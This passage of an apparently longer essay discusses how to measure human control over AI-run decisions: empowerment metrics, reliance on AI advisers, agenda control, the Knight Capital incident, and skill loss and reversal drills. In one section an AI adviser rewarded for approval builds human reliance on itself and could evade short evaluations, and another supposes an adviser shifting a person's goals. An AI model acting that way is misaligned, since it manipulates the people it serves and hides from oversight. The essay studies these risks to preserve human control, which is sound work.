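| Measure | Dead buttons | Unlabelled buttons | Labelled buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| POWER | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
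| Individual power | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Empowerment and POWER can also give the right answer if analysts allow for what the person knows. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which depends on its model of the world. A person who thinks every button is equally likely to do anything will estimate her empowerment as zero. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. The forum post suggests checking people's knowledge directly by testing how well they can predict a system's behaviour.

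Another problem with empowerment is that it counts control over things nobody wants. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an AI assistant can give a person control over four outcomes she might want or a board of seven switches that affect none of them. Over three steps, the useful controls give her about 3.7 bits of empowerment and the switches give her nine, so an assistant built to maximise empowerment would give her the switches. A shopping app could likewise offer customers a hundred colours of packaging while its software chose the products.

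Labels can also be wrong. If someone swaps the labels for rain and sunshine, a person who wants rain gets sunshine. An observer who knew about the swap could still work out from the weather what she wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this information *goal revelation*. In their two-goal example, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits when the results are swapped, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. Evidence that an economy responds differently to different wishes therefore doesn't show that people get what they want.

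### What people could secure without AI advice

Suppose a person has a remote control, and an AI system tells her what each button does. She can get any outcome she likes, but only as long as the AI tells the truth. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, therefore defines a person's power as what she could still guarantee whatever an AI adviser said. Oberman rejects two other measures, POWER because it averages over goals the person doesn't have, and empowerment because it can't be turned into a measure of how much she has lost by her own standards.

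Suppose a manager can find the right supplier herself, which saves her firm £100,000, and the wrong supplier saves nothing. If she follows AI advice without checking it 30% of the time, the worst possible adviser would cut her expected saving to £70,000. If she does so 80% of the time, it would fall to £20,000. With a good adviser she would lose nothing in either case, so the firm's accounts wouldn't show the difference. Like POWER, Oberman's formula uses the best plan available, so analysts would have to restrict it to plans she could think of.

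In Oberman's model, advice can also make people more reliant on it. If each round of advice leads the manager to start following the adviser in a tenth of the decisions she still makes independently, and she never goes back to deciding those herself, she follows it in about 65% of decisions after ten rounds. An adviser rewarded for approval may benefit from building this reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. A company that tested an AI adviser only in short sessions could miss the problem.

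The model leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own. It also assumes that people's wishes don't change, so it can't detect an adviser that gradually persuades the manager to want something else.

### Markets without members or votes

Coalition measures don't apply directly to a market, because a market has no membership list or voting rule. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) surveys attempts to apply Arrow's framework to economic choices. But the framework concerns rules that rank options for a whole society, and Hayek objected that a market has no such ranking.

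Economists could still look for decisive groups of buyers in a particular market. Suppose a firm will change a product if it loses a quarter of its sales. If households make 70% of purchases, any group of households that makes 25% of all purchases can force a change by buying elsewhere. If the household share falls to 22%, as it did after thirty years in the closed-loop economy described earlier, even a boycott by every household would fail. This connects the household consumption share more clearly to power, but economists would need to calculate the share separately for each industry, because a bakery might still sell almost everything to households when a steelworks sells them nothing. The calculation also assumes that buyers could organise and had another place to shop.

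Empowerment doesn't require members or votes, but one family's shopping has almost no effect on national prices. Its empowerment over those prices would be close to zero with or without AI, as it would have been in 1990. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the measure to groups and uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the future count. For a town's shoppers, the sensor might cover the range of food in local shops. Researchers would still need to know how those shops would respond to different patterns of buying to calculate the town's empowerment, and they can't learn that from receipts alone.

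### Boards, credit committees and pricing

Coalition measures can already be used where an organisation has a known set of voters and keeps records. For a company board, an auditor could list who votes, which members reliably follow an AI system, and who prepared the options. RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making.

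Some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) already publish every vote on a public blockchain. People vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a study in which participation averaged 6.3% and the top tenth of voters held 76.2% of the voting power. No DAO enforces a limit on the voting power of AI agents. If holders of 6.3% of the tokens voted and a simple majority won, an AI agent with 3.2% could settle the result alone. AI agents might also increase participation by making it easier for other holders to vote, so researchers would need to know whose instructions each agent followed.

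A voting index can include agenda control by counting whoever screens the options as a voter. Suppose an AI system screens 200 loan applications and passes 40 to a committee of five people, who decide by majority. A loan then needs the system's approval and three human votes, so the system in effect has a seat with a veto. Its decision changes the outcome in 50% of the possible combinations of the other votes, while each person's does so in 18.75%, half as often as without the screening. If any member could bring a rejected application to a vote, the system would formally lose its veto. The bank should then report how often members did so, because all 160 rejections would stand if nobody used that right.

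Pricing has no vote, but a company can compare what its managers wanted with what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that two figures from a system's logs give a minimum for goal revelation:

*P* log₂(*P*/*Q*) + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(1 − *Q*)).

*P* is how often people achieve the goal they were pursuing, and *Q* is how often they would achieve it by chance. Suppose a supermarket manager gives a pricing agent one of eight aims for each product, such as clearing the stock by Friday or matching a rival's price. She uses all eight equally often, and each week's prices achieve one of them on average, so *Q* is one in eight. If she achieves her aim 90% of the time, the minimum is 2.25 bits out of a possible three. It falls to 0.34 bits at 40% and to zero at 12.5%. It rises again to 0.19 bits if she never achieves her aim, as with the swapped labels, so the supermarket also has to check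 that *P* is above *Q*.

The manager would have to record her aim before seeing the result, because otherwise she might remember wanting whatever happened. The supermarket should also record who proposed each aim. If the pricing agent began suggesting aims and she accepted every one, the score could stay at 2.25 bits even though she no longer chose what the prices were meant to achieve.

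## Whether people could take decisions back

A supermarket manager who accepts every aim her pricing agent suggests may still direct the prices, if she could set a different aim whenever she wanted. People *exercise* control when they make or change a decision, and hold control *in reserve* when they leave a decision to somebody or something else but could still change it. Override rates and the human share of decisions measure exercised control. Reserve control depends on reversal capacity, the practical ability to take a decision back. Ordinary records contain little evidence of this capacity because nobody uses it on an ordinary day.

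### The owner who never intervenes

Suppose a woman owns a chain of hotels that AI systems run. She reads the results each month, likes them, and has not intervened for ten years. If she had wanted cheaper rooms or fewer hotels, she would have said so and the company would have complied, so she directs the chain in the sense used earlier. If only actual interventions counted, every owner who left a competent manager alone would count as powerless, and so would the people of the imagined veto economy, who seldom stop anything.

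But the argument assumes that her intervention would work. Ten years without intervening are no evidence of that, because an owner who had lost all control could have the same record. Whether she could intervene successfully depends on six conditions, each of which an auditor could measure.

| The owner must be able to | How this could fail at the hotels | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a problem | The system turns away guests with disabilities, and no report mentions it | Time from a planted fault to its discovery |
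| Understand it | Bookings fall and nobody can find out why | Share of planted faults that staff trace to the right cause |
| Act on her own authority | The supplier's contract forbids switching the system off | Share of systems that a named person may stop without anyone else's consent |
| Find people with the skill | Nobody left at the company can set room rates | Number of staff who pass a test without AI |
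| Act in time | The system signs a year's contracts overnight | Time to stop the system, against the time until the damage becomes unacceptable |
| Bear the cost | Switching systems would use up two years' profit | Cost of switching, as a share of annual profit |

The intervention fails if any one of the six conditions fails, so an average of the six scores is misleading. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six hold together only about 53% of the time.

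### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old code, which no longer counted the shares it had bought or sold and so kept trading. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC.

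Knight had the right to disconnect its own router, but the SEC found that it had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the fault, but staff did not generally read messages of that type. After the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where they came from, because the account mixed trades from several sources. Technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

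The account had a limit of $2 million. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, so only software that blocked further orders could have enforced it. Knight's monitoring tool relied on somebody watching a screen, which did not display the limit.

People have enough time to stop a process themselves only if

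time to notice + time to understand + time to stop < tolerable loss ÷ loss per minute.

Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. If it could have absorbed $50 million, its staff had five minutes to notice the problem, investigate it and disconnect the system. The investigation seems to have taken up most of the 45 minutes, and a standing rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have removed that delay. The review times that AI companies report would be more informative if they were also compared with how quickly an error does serious damage, since a two-hour delay may be harmless for one kind of error and ruinous for another.

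### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges deal with the speed of automated trading by deciding in advance when trading will stop. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes the American rules. Trading halts across all markets for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., and again if the fall reaches 13% before then. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a band around its average for the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds. People choose these thresholds without time pressure, and software applies them immediately, which gives traders some minutes to think.

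Much shorter pauses may help too. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an automatic mechanism stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery because it gave traders the chance to enter, change or cancel orders. But the company was describing its own safeguard, and five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out what is happening, so trading programs probably did much of the responding.

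A circuit breaker also has to monitor the activity it is meant to stop. Knight was a net buyer of 80 stocks and a net seller of 74, so its trades did not necessarily move the whole index far in either direction. A pause in one stock would not have stopped Knight's router from trading the other 153, so stopping the router required a limit inside Knight.

Knight could safely stop trading, because it would make no new mistakes if it sent no orders. But a hospital has to keep treating patients while it investigates its scheduling system, and a supermarket has to keep ordering food or its shelves will soon be empty. In most of the economy, people who switch a system off must also be able to do its work.

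### Evidence of skill loss

The most discussed field evidence that people lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. One measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI by the same 19 doctors. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31%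 lower.

The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which makes the fall more striking but also harder to explain as lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggests that they may have changed their habits or been overworked. The centres' total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long the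 doctors spent looking.

The largest later test found no significant loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
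|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would be good for reversal capacity, because people can recover a habit of attention faster than they can retrain. But AI had not improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss of up to about a quarter in the odds of detection. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after AI arrived, although doctors' growing experience could have hidden one.

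*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, rates the Polish result as an early "signal" from a single study. The Norwegian trial, which the review does not count, further weakens the case for lasting loss.

Experiments outside medicine give better evidence of an immediate drop in unaided performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people with AI help solved more of the first 12 problems than a control group and gave up less often. Once the researchers removed the help, these people solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more. More people had dropped out of the control group, which may have inflated the difference, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address this. Skipping more problems suggests reduced effort as well as reduced ability.

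In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more. More important for employers, people's results with AI overstated how well they did afterwards on their own, so a hotel chain can't judge its staff's ability to set room rates from the rates they set with AI.

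### RAND's recommendation and drills without AI

In the RAND report that models decisive coalitions, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations "benchmark reversibility capacity" by assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if the loss of agency accelerated. To keep that ability, organisations would have to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate. The recommendation is sound because it covers reserve control, which a count of human decisions leaves out. To turn it into a benchmark, an organisation would have to specify which decisions people should be able to resume, how well, how soon and for how long.

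Those details greatly change the answer. Suppose an insurer has ten claims officers, each approving 20,000 AI decisions a week. An officer can decide about 200 claims a week herself, so people would need 1,000 officers to take back all 200,000 decisions. If the insurer planned to take back only the largest 5% of claims and delay the rest, it would need 50.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how to calculate the reserve. If a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training first helps *L* periods after an interruption begins, then

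skill needed at the start = skill required ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1).

Suppose the insurer loses 10% of its able officers each month, and new ones are ready four months after the AI fails. It needs 69 at the start to have at least 50 in each of those four months, because 50 ÷ 0.9³ is 68.6. An insurer that started with exactly 50 would fall short from the second month, even if its retraining went to plan.

The inputs can come from a drill like the one Gan and Gan propose, which tests people without AI and uses planted errors where real ones are too rare. Repeating the test would show how quickly skill fades. The tests have to be fairly large, because one with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases can distinguish a weak reserve from a strong one but can't reliably detect a single month's decline.

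Some industries already require workers to stay in practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency could not easily determine how often pilots did so.

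Better AI can make drills more necessary. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, a more informative automated checker raises an organisation's detection of errors from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. The organisation then stops routine practice, and when the checker fails, its staff catch 21.5% of errors instead of 75%. These are outputs of a model, not observations. *The Institutional Window* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different route. In its model, the share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill constant is

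*γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*),

where *π* is how often the AI fails, *φ* is how fast people learn and *γ* is how fast they forget. If people learn and forget at the same rate, the share is 80% when the AI fails in a quarter of cases and 95% when it fails in one in twenty. The model assumes that people learn from the AI's failures, so it probably exaggerates wherever they also learn from routine cases.

Organisations that skip the drills may not be able to take decisions back just by switching the AI off later. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that after removing an AI system, an organisation may still lack skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in human judgement. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models a threshold below which capacity stays low even after AI use returns to its old level. If real organisations have such thresholds, a yearly benchmark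 should trigger retraining well before they reach one.

### Skills that were not worth keeping

One view is that an economy would waste a great deal of time by keeping every skill its machines had replaced. Few people today can do long division as fast as a Victorian clerk, for example, and hardly anybody minds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lends this view some support by contrasting the thin evidence on AI with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way.

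The reply works for arithmetic because calculators are cheap, come from many makers, and can be checked against one another. If one breaks, another calculator can serve as the reserve. People also still choose which sums to do. Gan and Gan likewise accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second independent check or can safely postpone the decision.

A replacement doesn't help if it would break down at the same time as the original. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives the example of a cyber-attack that suddenly leaves doctors without AI support. Two diagnostic systems built on the same model could also fail together. Average error rates can hide this risk. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors over a long period, compared with 15% for the organisation with the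 worst. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23% for the other.

The reply also fails if people need the skill to judge the machine or to decide what they want from it. A town whose planners have never drawn up a transport plan can still reject one proposed by an AI system, but may be unable to describe a better one. The reply also requires the machine to do better than people did before they had it. At the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI. This was a higher rate than the same doctors achieved without AI in those months, but no better than their rate before AI was introduced.

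### When every firm has to reverse at once

A successful drill in one company can overstate what an economy could do. Suppose ten insurers each need 50 extra officers in an emergency, and all ten plan to get them from the same agency, which has 100 retired officers. Any one insurer would pass its drill. But if a fault in a shared AI model hit all ten at once, they would need 500 officers and the agency could supply only 100. A regulator could discover the shortfall by collecting the ten plans and counting each retired officer once.

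One company's drill also leaves the rest of the economy automated, with suppliers' agents still taking orders and the bank's software still approving payments. If people took decisions back across the whole economy, human buyers would need human sellers and lenders, so a realistic drill would have to include a whole supply chain.

Competition can make a single firm's drill overstate how hard it is to return decisions to people. An insurer that takes a week to decide claims by hand will lose customers to rivals that pay within a minute. It may conclude that it can't afford to reverse, which may be true if it acts alone. If every insurer had to decide claims by hand, customers would have no faster rival to go to. Market-wide circuit breakers work this way, since they halt trading for everyone and no trader loses business to competitors during the halt. The cost of switching therefore needs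 two estimates, one for a firm that acts alone and one for a change required by law across the industry.

Firms also have little reason to pay for a reserve of trained workers that other firms can hire away. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that practising to take over from AI also gives workers skills that are valuable in the labour market. An insurer that trains 69 officers may lose 20 of them to a rival that trains none. Each firm might then decide to hire in an emergency instead of training, which works only while some other firm still trains people. Licensing rules like those for reactor operators would spread the cost by requiring every firm to keep its own staff in practice.

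An economy-wide reversal would also need someone with the authority to order it. No insurer can make its competitors go back to human decisions, so the order would have to come from a regulator or a legislature, whose own staff might depend on the same AI systems. A national exercise could test whether officials can agree on an order without those systems, and how long that takes. It couldn't show whether other countries would follow. If they didn't, exporters would face the same problem as an insurer that reverses alone.
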